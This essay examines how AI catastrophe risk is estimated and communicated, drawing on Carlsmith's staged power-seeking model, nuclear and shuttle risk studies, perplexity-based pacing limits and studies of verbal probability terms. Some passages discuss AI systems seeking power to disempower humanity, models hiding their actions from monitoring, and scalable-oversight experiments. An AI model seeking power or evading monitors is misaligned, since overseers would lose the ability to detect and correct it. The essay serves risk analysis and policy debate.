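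Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes marginal risk from absolute risk. Marginal risk is what the company's models add to the risk from other developers' models, and absolute risk is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk can be small even when absolute risk is large. Anthropic concluded in February that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", which requires weighing a benefit against a "low" risk. If "low" meant a 0.1% chance of extinction, the expected loss would be eight million lives. The conclusion could still be right, but readers can't check it from the rating.

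### Multiplying the stages of a disaster

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, tried to put a number on each part of such an argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). To work out how likely AI systems were to permanently take control from humanity by 2070, he split the event into six stages and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

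| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| AI that won't seek power is much harder to build than AI that will but looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
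| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%. As with Bengio's estimate, a reader can change one part and recalculate. For example, raising the third stage from 40% to 80% doubles the result to about 10%.

By 2022, Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to over 10%. Reviewers who gave probabilities for similar stages got totals ranging from far below 1% to well above 50%. The model helped them see where they disagreed but did little to reduce the disagreement.

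Multiplying probabilities magnifies small differences between them. Suppose a disaster needs five stages. An expert who gives each a probability of 0.6 gets 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A colleague who gives each 0.8 gets 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Both think every stage is more likely than not, and neither could easily prove the other wrong about any of them, yet one total is about four times the other. Reporting either total to a decimal place, as 7.8% or 32.8%, would be false precision even though the arithmetic is correct.

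The number of stages also affects the estimate. People who dislike extreme answers may put 70% or 80% on a stage that is almost certain once the earlier ones have happened, and every such stage lowers the product. Nate Silver made this mistake with Trump's six hurdles. A staged model can also leave out routes to disaster. Carlsmith's covers AI systems that seize power, but not terrorists who use AI to make a virus. If his 5% were exactly right, the total chance of an AI catastrophe would be at least 5%.

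Averages cause a different problem when estimates span orders of magnitude. Suppose the true probability of each of three stages is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.01. The average for each stage is 0.455, and multiplying the three averages gives about 9%. But if the stages are unrelated, there is a one-in-eight chance that the risk is 73% and a seven-in-eight chance that it is below 1%, so it is never close to 9%.

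Alex Bates applied this reasoning to Carlsmith's model in *Dissolving AI Risk* (2022). He drew many random combinations from the range of answers people had given for each stage, rather than multiplying the average estimates. Most combinations gave a fairly low risk and a few gave a very high one, so hardly any were close to the average.

The 9% is still the right figure for buying insurance, but only if the stages are unrelated. If the same factor makes all three stages likely, their probabilities will be high or low together, and the average risk rises to 36%. Models that multiply averages usually leave out this correlation, which can matter more than any single estimate.

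### A model with some data in it

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has modelled a more familiar danger, cyberattacks aided by AI. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack. For each, they estimated how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it does. They broke down the chance of success by the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

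In a made-up example, ten criminal groups each attack 12 times a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim £2 million. The expected damage is 10 × 12 × 0.05 × £2 million, or £12 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attacks and the success rate, the expected damage rises to £48 million a year.

Barrett and colleagues took AI models' scores on two sets of hacking problems and asked how much a model with a given score would help a real attacker. Some answers came from human experts, who revised them after seeing one another's, and others came from AI models playing the part of experts. A computer then drew values at random from the ranges in these answers many thousands of times, producing a spread of estimates instead of a single figure.

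The benchmark score is measured, but linking it to a criminal's success takes judgement, because solving a hacking puzzle isn't the same as robbing a hospital. Cyberattacks happen every day, though, so analysts can start from real records and compare the model with next year's attacks. They can't do that with Carlsmith's fifth stage. Formal models stand on firmer ground when people have observed the stages, and splitting an unprecedented event into six unprecedented stages doesn't give analysts that evidence.

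### Reactors and space shuttles

Engineers have tried this method on disasters they had never seen. A team led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT spent three years preparing the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The team traced how failures of valves, pumps and operators could combine to melt a reactor's core, and estimated the chance of a meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

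The physicist Harold Lewis led a review of the study for the commission in 1978. His group praised the method and wanted regulators to use it more widely. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was sure the study had greatly understated their margins of error. It was harshest about the summary, the part that politicians and the public read, because the summary played down the uncertainty and was easy to misuse. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

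Two months later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, and operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water. Rasmussen's study had shown that small leaks and human errors were more dangerous than the sudden break in a huge pipe that regulators had worried about most.

The headline probability did less well. By 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years. At a rate of one meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, fewer than one would be expected, but there had been at least five, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The study examined only two reactors, both American, so this isn't a fair test of it. But three of the five meltdowns were at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled the backup power of several reactors, and the Lewis group thought the study had handled such shared causes poorly.

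A shared cause can make two failures much more likely to happen together. If two pumps each fail once in 100 years and the failures are unrelated, the chance of both failing in the same year is one in 10,000. If a flood that ruins both comes once in 1,000 years, the true chance is about 11 times higher, however carefully the engineers have tested the pumps.

Anthropic's safety argument has a similar weak point. It depends on alignment tests, monitoring and the company's experience with earlier models. These protections are less separate than they look, because all of them work less well if a model can hide what it is doing. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if models had strong covert abilities.

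After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated. He found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from one in 100, from working engineers, to one in 100,000, from managers. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

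NASA lost a shuttle on two of 135 flights, or about one in 68. The engineers' estimate was close, while the managers' was too low by a factor of more than 1,000. Even the engineers' estimate may have been too low for the early flights, for which a later NASA study put the risk at about one in nine. Congress could have seen from this disagreement within NASA that the managers' number was unsafe to rely on, but only if it had been shown both numbers.

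AI companies also have people on both sides of the launch decision. Anthropic published two reviews of its October 2025 report, one internal and one by METR, which gave readers more information than NASA gave Congress. The company was less open to outsiders in August, when the trust that oversees it could have asked for an external review but did not.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

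Aviation regulators set a limit of about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered whether AI should have numerical limits too, such as a chance of less than one in 10,000 a year that a model causes more than 1,000 deaths.

They liked limits on risk in principle, because risk is what people care about and capability is only one of its causes. A dangerous capability does little harm if nobody can access it. But they thought current risk estimates were too unreliable to use for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommended that companies set a limit on risk, use it to choose limits on capability, and then rely mainly on the capability limits. Regulators would ideally set the risk limits, because a company shouldn't decide how much danger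 other people must accept.

This is a sensible compromise, but it still relies on a weak estimate, because somebody has to judge which capability corresponds to one death in 10,000, or one disaster. The advantage is that they can make that judgement once, in public and before a particular release, when less money depends on the answer.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets companies express their risk estimates as a probability, a score or a word such as "moderate". Makers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to identify serious risks, including loss of control, model how the harm could come about, and estimate its probability and severity. They also define in advance which levels of risk they would accept. A company that rates its risk as "low" can therefore comply if it explains why.

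In 2025 Tegmark, the physicist from Sanders's April panel, told the *Guardian* that companies should calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence, as physicists had calculated whether the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. He called the chance of losing control the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, who reportedly approved the bomb test after putting the chance of ignition at slightly less than one in three million.

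That precedent may rest on a garbled memory, though people cite the number as a model of careful calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported from an interview with Compton that three in a million was the most risk he would have accepted, which is a limit, not a result. The physicist Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem, later denied that there had ever been such a probability, because the calculations had ruled out ignition.

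Tegmark has tried the calculation himself and told the *Guardian* that he got 90%. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games. They estimated that a supervisor facing an opponent 400 points stronger, on a scale like the one used to rate chess players, would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three games. Anyone can rerun the games, but a risk estimate based on them depends mostly on a guess about whether such games, one of which is a party game about spotting liars, resemble controlling a superintelligence.

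### Pacing AI by perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit that does not require estimating the probability of harm. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki suggested companies agree on limits based on how well their models predict text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the president, Greg Brockman, backed the measure a week later. They called it their "closest approximation of model IQ".

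The measure is perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. At each point in a text from outside its training data, a model gives a probability to every possible next word. Testers grade each prediction with the forecasters' logarithmic score, average the scores over the whole text and reverse the sign to get the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right word a one-in-ten chance has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10, the same as if it were picking at random from ten words.

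OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own files. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen about seven times faster since then, by about 0.156 a year. None of the expert surveys could have revealed this acceleration. Publishing the losses also had a drawback for OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that it shows competitors where OpenAI stands.

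In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with his own company's figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from a later stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems.

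*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, gives the scores he cited. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5, respectively, on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also thought that companies could cheat with almost no sacrifice, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme case. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be brilliant, but it would give zero probability to a word such as "zebra", so its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but might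 miss a subtler one.

Perplexity can mislead even when nobody cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proved that it doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it also rewards confidence. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions:

- Model A gets nine right, giving the true answer 60% each time, and gives it 40% on the tenth. Its perplexity is about 1.7.
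- Model B gets eight right, giving the true answer 95% each time, and gives it 30% on the other two. Its perplexity is about 1.3.

Model B makes twice as many mistakes and has the better perplexity.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that misbehave. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some of the recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) also favours focusing on monitoring and on how much of the research AI does.

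Pachocki had conceded some of this. Larsen and colleagues list four weaknesses he named, including the difficulty of comparing companies and the neglect of progress after the first stage of training. They still support the limit because it would slow progress somewhat and companies could improve it later. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and that progress would then jump when somebody lifted or broke the limit.

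Hubinger's estimate is about the event that people fear, which nobody can measure. Testers can measure perplexity to several decimal places, but nobody knows how much danger goes with a given value. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman have not proposed a first limit or said who would check it. They want the limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so somebody will have to judge when monitoring stops working and which perplexity that corresponds to.

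## Do numbers mislead readers more than words do?

Hubinger put the risk of extinction at over 10%, while Anthropic rated its models' risk "low" without giving a percentage. If Stirling is right, a percentage is more likely to mislead than a word, because readers take it for firmer knowledge than it is. Psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of this idea, mostly on military officers and people reading climate reports. Their results mostly favour numbers, but they didn't test the situations that worry Stirling most.

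### What "a serious possibility" meant

In March 1951 American intelligence officials told the government that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent, who sat on the board behind the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 80 to 20 against an attack to 80 to 20 in favour.

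Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reported a survey with a similar result. People broadly agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed about many other terms.

A vague phrase may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs disaster in 1961. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) recount that America's military chiefs privately gave the invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. They told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success", which he took as good odds. The general who wrote the report had meant "not too good". In 1977 he still regretted leaving out the figure, though nobody can know whether seeing it would have stopped Kennedy.

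David Budescu, a psychologist, has measured this kind of misunderstanding among readers of the UN climate panel's reports. The panel defines terms such as "very likely", which means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely", which means one below 10%. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences from a report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the panel could have meant.

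Among the 65 who saw no definitions, only 3% gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely above 90%. About half gave a range for "very unlikely" that lay entirely above 10% and so missed the intended meaning. Another 67 volunteers could click to open the panel's table of definitions, but did hardly any better on these two terms.

A later study covered almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) reports that readers in every sample took the IPCC's probability terms to mean values closer to 50% than intended. Fordham University reports that the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words each time helped a lot, and doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms.

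Even then, only about 40% of people gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some readers' own views of how likely the events were may have influenced their answers. Showing readers a number therefore doesn't guarantee that they will report what the author meant.

The definitions are partly at fault. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built new scales from how people ordinarily use the words. About 40% of British and Australian readers' answers fitted the new climate scale, compared with 26% for the panel's own scale.

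Anthropic's "very low" is harder to interpret than any of these terms because the company attaches no percentage to it. One reader could take it to mean 5% and another one in a million, and each could claim to have understood the report.

### How much accuracy words lose

Kent wanted analysts to use a fixed list of words with odds attached. His first list had 11 grades, but he cut it to five after deciding that the evidence didn't support such fine distinctions. Colleagues whom he called "poets" objected even to the shorter list, and one accused him of giving language "a bogus precision".

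Friedman and colleagues tested how many levels of probability forecasters can meaningfully distinguish. They took 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 people between 2011 and 2015 on 380 questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band, as if the forecaster had used a word instead of a number, and scored it again. With two bands, for example, a forecast of 90% becomes 75%. If the event happens, this raises the forecast's Brier score, a measure of error, from 0.01 to about 0.06.

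| Bands | Example of wording | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | "We believe" | 31% | 562% |
| Three | "Moderate confidence" | 12% | 236% |
| Seven, of equal width | "Very unlikely" | 1.9% | 40% |
| Seven, narrower at the ends | The official American list since 2015 | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were already tiny. For forecasters as a whole, using a well-designed list of seven terms reduced accuracy by less than 1%. The study is therefore strong evidence against phrases such as "we believe", but much weaker evidence against a good list. However, the calculation assumes that readers know exactly what range of probabilities each word stands for, and most of Budescu's readers did not.

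This result may not extend to forecasts of extinction. The forecasters made their predictions an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data can't cover forecasts several years ahead. Forecasters with practice or an hour's training were also better at using fine distinctions, but nobody can practise forecasting extinctions.

The results for low probabilities are also mixed. In the lowest of the seven equal bands (0 to 14%), rounding slightly improved the typical score for forecasters as a whole. The improvement was 7.5% under the logarithmic score. Only the superforecasters clearly lost accuracy. Friedman told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large on very rare events, but these figures show that only for the best forecasters. His co-author Barbara Mellers told the museum that concerns about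 false precision "can be real", though she thought words did more harm in geopolitical forecasting.

Most of the dispute over AI is about estimates within that lowest band. The superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and a 10% estimate would all be rounded to 7%. The largest is about 26 times the smallest, so rounding would hide a major disagreement. But Friedman and colleagues had to check forecasts against outcomes to show that small differences between them were informative. Without outcomes for the AI estimates, nobody can tell whether the gap between 3% and 10% reflects any real knowledge of the risk.

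### Officers who read numbers

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested Stirling's worry most directly, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*. They gave 208 national security officials, most of them military officers, three invented cases: a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. In the rescue case, some officials read that analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound, while others read that there was "a 65 percent chance". All the officials then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting to learn more.

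If numbers create an illusion of rigour, officials who read them should be more willing to act and less interested in further information. The researchers repeated the test with 1,458 members of the public and gave only the hostage case to another 199 officials.

| Readers | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|
| 208 officials, three cases | −0.10, which could be chance |
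| 199 officials, hostage case | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public, three cases | −0.45 |

The 199 officials also became more inclined to wait, by almost a full point. Both effects in that group were about half a standard deviation, which is substantial for a change of wording.

The extra caution may have come from the particular numbers used. Friedman and colleagues replaced "very likely" with 80%, "likely" with 65% and "unlikely" with 35%, but an earlier review they cite found that people typically use these words to mean about 85%, 69% and 16%. In the hostage case, officials who read numbers may therefore have seen a mission with a 52% chance of success (0.65 × 0.80) and a 35% chance of harming civilians, while those who read "unlikely" for the civilian risk and words for the other odds imagined about 59% and 16%. If so, the words made the raid look better than the analysts meant, as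 in the Bay of Pigs. But the less attractive odds would have lowered support among those who read numbers, which could have hidden a modest increase from an illusion of rigour.

Every version of the hostage case also included a warning that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Because the officials always saw this warning, the experiment does not show how readers treat a number once its qualification has been dropped, as happened when one news report of Hubinger's estimate left out "personally". The experiment also did not compare a round figure with a more exact one, such as 10% with 9.7%.

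### Officials who give numbers

Numbers did more harm to the people making the estimates than to the people reading them. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked the 208 officials and 1,561 members of the public 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered with percentages and others chose from seven words. Officials who used percentages gave answers averaging 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for officials who used words. The officials who used percentages also had Brier scores that were 14% worse.

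The size of the gap depends on which number the researchers assign to each word. It shrank to 6% when they used the values from the earlier review. The gap came mainly from the weakest estimators, and the better half showed no reliable difference. Friedman and colleagues suspect that training would remove most of it.

This bias pushes people towards certainty in either direction. It might help to explain Yampolskiy's 99.99%, but it could equally lead a sceptic to say "one in a million" when "unlikely" would have been fairer. So it is no reason to think that AI catastrophe estimates are too high overall.

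More recently, Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 national security officials. According to The Japan Times (2025), they came from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, made more than 60,000 assessments, and tended to be overconfident. Two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. That is encouraging for anyone who briefs officials on AI, but Friedman tested how well the officials judged probabilities themselves, not how they respond to an expert's figure.

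### Does showing a range cost trust?

Experts and officials may leave out uncertainty because they fear people will stop believing them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether uncertainty reduces trust in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, some people read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

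The verbal warning lowered trust in the number by about one point on a seven-point scale. The range lowered it by only 0.2 points, which could have been chance. Across the first four experiments, the range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal warning by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% about as much with the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" as without it.

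Two other results are less reassuring. Adding the word "estimated" didn't make readers think the number was any less certain, so the word probably won't convey a speaker's doubt. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made no clear difference to how uncertain readers thought the number was. A reader might therefore react to "8% to 12%" much as they would to "1% to 50%", although the second estimate is far less precise.

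The experiments used official statistics about the present, with fairly narrow ranges. Jan Leike's 10–90% estimate for doom is a forecast that covers most of the scale. Some readers might respect him for admitting how little he knows, while others might decide that he has nothing useful to say. The experiments are not a reliable guide to which reaction would be more common.

### Two estimates of 10%

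A range and a probability still don't show what an estimate is based on. Suppose two engineers each put the chance that their rocket will fail at 10%. The first has watched 1,000 launches of the same model, and 100 failed. The second has a new model and a hunch, which she gives about as much weight as ten launches with one failure.

Both engineers start with an estimate of 10%. If each engineer's next three launches all fail, the first should raise her estimate only to 10.3% (103 in 1,003), while the second should raise hers to 31% (4 in 13).

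Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, call what separates the engineers confidence, meaning how sound a basis someone has for a probability. They divide it into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence:** how far the estimate depends on facts about the case, and how far on what the analyst assumed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how widely sensible people could differ about the probability.
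- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much the estimate would probably change if the analyst kept studying the question.

Low confidence in a judgement sometimes stops leaders from acting on it, even when the probability is high. In 2007 the director of the CIA, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush that a reactor in the Syrian desert was surely part of a nuclear weapons programme. But Hayden's analysts could not find the rest of the programme, so he gave the judgement "low confidence". Bush decided not to bomb the site, partly because he wanted firmer evidence before a pre-emptive attack. Waiting also carried little risk, since the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon.

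Friedman and Zeckhauser then tested whether officials use such information when they have it. They gave 223 national security officials three cases and varied the probability (for example, between 60% and 75%) and each of the three parts of confidence. All four affected the officials' answers. When the analysts said more study was unlikely to change their minds, disagreement among them raised officials' willingness to wait from 4.3 to 5.0 on the seven-point scale. When more study could help, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed.

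Hubinger's "over 10%" does badly on the first two parts. Nobody has seen AI cause an extinction, and informed people's estimates range from far below 1% to above 90%. How it does on the third part is less clear. Argument hardly changed the forecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament, but evidence about the pace of AI progress would probably change the expert panel's estimates.

Weak evidence isn't always a reason to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that on very speculative questions, further study may not improve the estimate before the decision is due. President Obama had analysts look for more evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. By the spring of 2011 they had run out of practical ways to find it, and delay gave bin Laden more time to leave. Obama ordered the raid while senior officials' estimates of the chance that bin Laden was there still ranged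 from 60% to 95%.

Kent gave no odds at all for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. He called them only "possible" and hoped readers would plan for them anyway. This is close to Stirling's distinction between risk and uncertainty, even though Kent spent years urging his colleagues to tie their words to definite odds. The drawback is that "possible" covers very different chances, from an asteroid strike next year to a coin landing heads.

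None of the three parts of confidence covers what Stirling calls ambiguity. Two officials could agree on the probability, the evidence and the value of further study, and still disagree about whether a lower risk of extinction justifies waiting longer for new medicines.

### An experiment with legislators

These studies test one part of Stirling's first charge, that precise probabilities make people think experts know more than they do. Officials who read numbers with a warning attached did not behave as if the numbers had misled them. His charge that numbers hide framing and values is harder to test this way, because the researchers chose the only two options officials rated, the raid and waiting. Officials could explain their views in a few sentences, but were not asked for other options, such as negotiating with the kidnappers. The studies do not test his political charge, which concerns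 how people use numbers in arguments, because every official answered alone.

An experiment on AI could cover more of this. Congress has only 535 members, most of whom would decline to take part, but the United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. Researchers could give each of them a one-page briefing on the same AI bill, with one of four statements about the risk:

- A named expert says that there is "a serious risk" of human extinction.
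- The briefing puts the chance of extinction at 10%, without a source.
- The named expert puts it at 10% within ten years, and calls this a personal judgement.
- Several experts give different figures, each with the assumptions behind it.

The legislators would rate how well founded the claim is and how strongly they support the bill. They would also list any other measures they want to consider before voting. Small groups would then discuss the bill, and the researchers would record how many of those measures they brought up. Finally, each legislator would write an absent colleague a short note about the risk, which would show how often legislators keep the words "personal judgement".

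The researchers would need about 175 legislators per statement, or 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two statements. The group discussions would need more legislators, because members of a group influence one another.

If the unsourced 10% seemed better founded than the expert's words or the expert's own 10%, that would support Stirling's first charge. If it also led legislators to list and discuss fewer alternatives, that would support his political charge. If legislators listed and discussed just as few alternatives when the expert used words, the cause would be the expert's authority, and removing the number would not help.

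Stirling also suspects that politicians choose a policy first and look for a figure afterwards. To check, the researchers could ask legislators for their views on the bill, then a month later let them pick one of several published estimates to quote in a speech. If supporters mostly chose high estimates and opponents low ones, they would be using the figures to justify positions they already held.

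Another version could vary the size of the number. Published estimates differ so much that researchers could show legislators different figures without inventing any. They could also describe the same figure as hopeful or alarming, as Lina Khan and Hubinger did with similar figures. If legislators supported the bill equally at 1% and at 10%, they would be reacting to the presence of a number and ignoring its size.

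## When does a probability settle a choice, and when does it hide one?

A legislator may have good reasons to support an AI bill just as strongly at a 1% chance of extinction as at 10%. A precaution with small enough downsides is worth taking at either figure, and a very harmful one may not be worth taking even at 10%. The size of the number matters most for policies between these extremes, where a single percentage can leave out much of what a legislator needs to know.

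### Deciding without a number

A government that declines to estimate the chance of catastrophe still has to decide what to do about AI. If it does nothing, it acts as though the chance were too small to justify a precaution, and if it bans superintelligence, it acts as though the chance were large enough. Similarly, Sunstein (2014), who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, observes in *The Limits of Quantification* that an agency spends a specific amount to protect people whether or not it admits to making a trade-off.

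Stating a risk as a number makes it easier to challenge. A minister who calls the risk "below 0.1%" rather than "negligible" has to explain why the median estimate from AI experts in the 2022 tournament was 30 times higher.

Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends percentages against the common complaint that they imply knowledge nobody has. It argues that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence, and that listeners can ask about the evidence. The post accepts that probabilities about AI are shakier than those about elections, but argues that a vague word would be just as shaky and harder to compare with other people's views.

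The post's defence goes too far when it says that someone who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the chance at 50%. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) illustrate the problem in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* with an imaginary lecture called "Cydophines and Abordites". Someone who knows nothing about either group might put the chance that all cydophines are abordites at 50%. But there are at least four ways the two groups could be related, and treating those as equally likely gives 25%. Similarly, the chance of extinction is 50% if the options are "extinction or no extinction", but a third if they are "extinction, permanent disempowerment or neither". The post's main point still holds, because people do know something about AI, including that most technologies have not destroyed the world.

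### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage put the defence of numbers into mathematical form. He set out a short list of rules for consistent choice and proved that anyone who follows them chooses as if they had assigned a single probability to every event and a value to every outcome, then picked the option with the highest expected value. Franzoni and Stephan named their scoring method after this theory, which is called subjective expected utility.

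The most disputed rule is the sure-thing principle, under which people should ignore any case in which their options have the same result. Suppose two AI laws would have identical results if AI progress stalls. A government choosing between them should compare only their results if progress continues, however good or bad a stall would be.

Savage's rules concern preferences between options, so people who accept them seem committed to a probability for every event, including events that have never happened. Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the economist Milton Friedman drew that conclusion and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

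Sunstein is not persuaded that people's choices show they know the odds. An observer could work out probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but the dogs may still have no idea what the real odds are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* adds that probabilities derived from people's choices need not match their beliefs, though a match may be the best explanation of the choices.

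The theorem also does not determine what the probability should be. Gilboa and colleagues point out that someone who is certain that smoking is harmless breaks none of Savage's rules. So Savage gives a reason to have a number, but no reason to prefer Hubinger's to anyone else's.

### Ellsberg's urn and the case for a range

Ellsberg, whose pair of urns Franzoni and Stephan borrowed, also devised a test with a single urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown mix. The table shows what four bets pay for each color drawn.

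| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On red | £100 | £0 | £0 |
| On blue | £0 | £100 | £0 |
| On red or yellow | £100 | £0 | £100 |
| On blue or yellow | £0 | £100 | £100 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know how many red balls there are. For the same reason, they would rather bet on blue or yellow than on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more likely than blue, while the second implies that blue is more likely than red, because yellow is included in both bets. The choices also break the sure-thing principle, since a yellow ball pays the same on both bets in each pair.

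Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described such choices as deliberate and orderly. People who make them act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests, though they don't expect it to happen. Savage broke his own rules when Ellsberg tested him.

Philosophers who think these choices are rational represent a belief with a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold a precise view that fits the evidence. For Ellsberg's urn, every member puts the probability of red at one third, but their figures for blue range from zero to two thirds. The choice is easy if every member favours the same option, but if they disagree, the evidence doesn't settle it and the person choosing needs another way to decide.

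Gilboa and colleagues imagine an American government deciding whether to attack a country that may be building nuclear weapons. Its experts disagree, and war looks right if the chance of a working weapon within a year is 90% but wrong if it is 20%. They argue that it would be irrational to pick 90% arbitrarily and go to war. The government could instead keep to a default, such as peace, unless it has good reason not to, or it could guard against the worst case. They think neither alternative is perfectly rational, but neither is inventing a number. The philosopher Isaac Levi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, held that someone may refuse to give a definite figure out of "a very clear and cool judgement" that the evidence doesn't support one.

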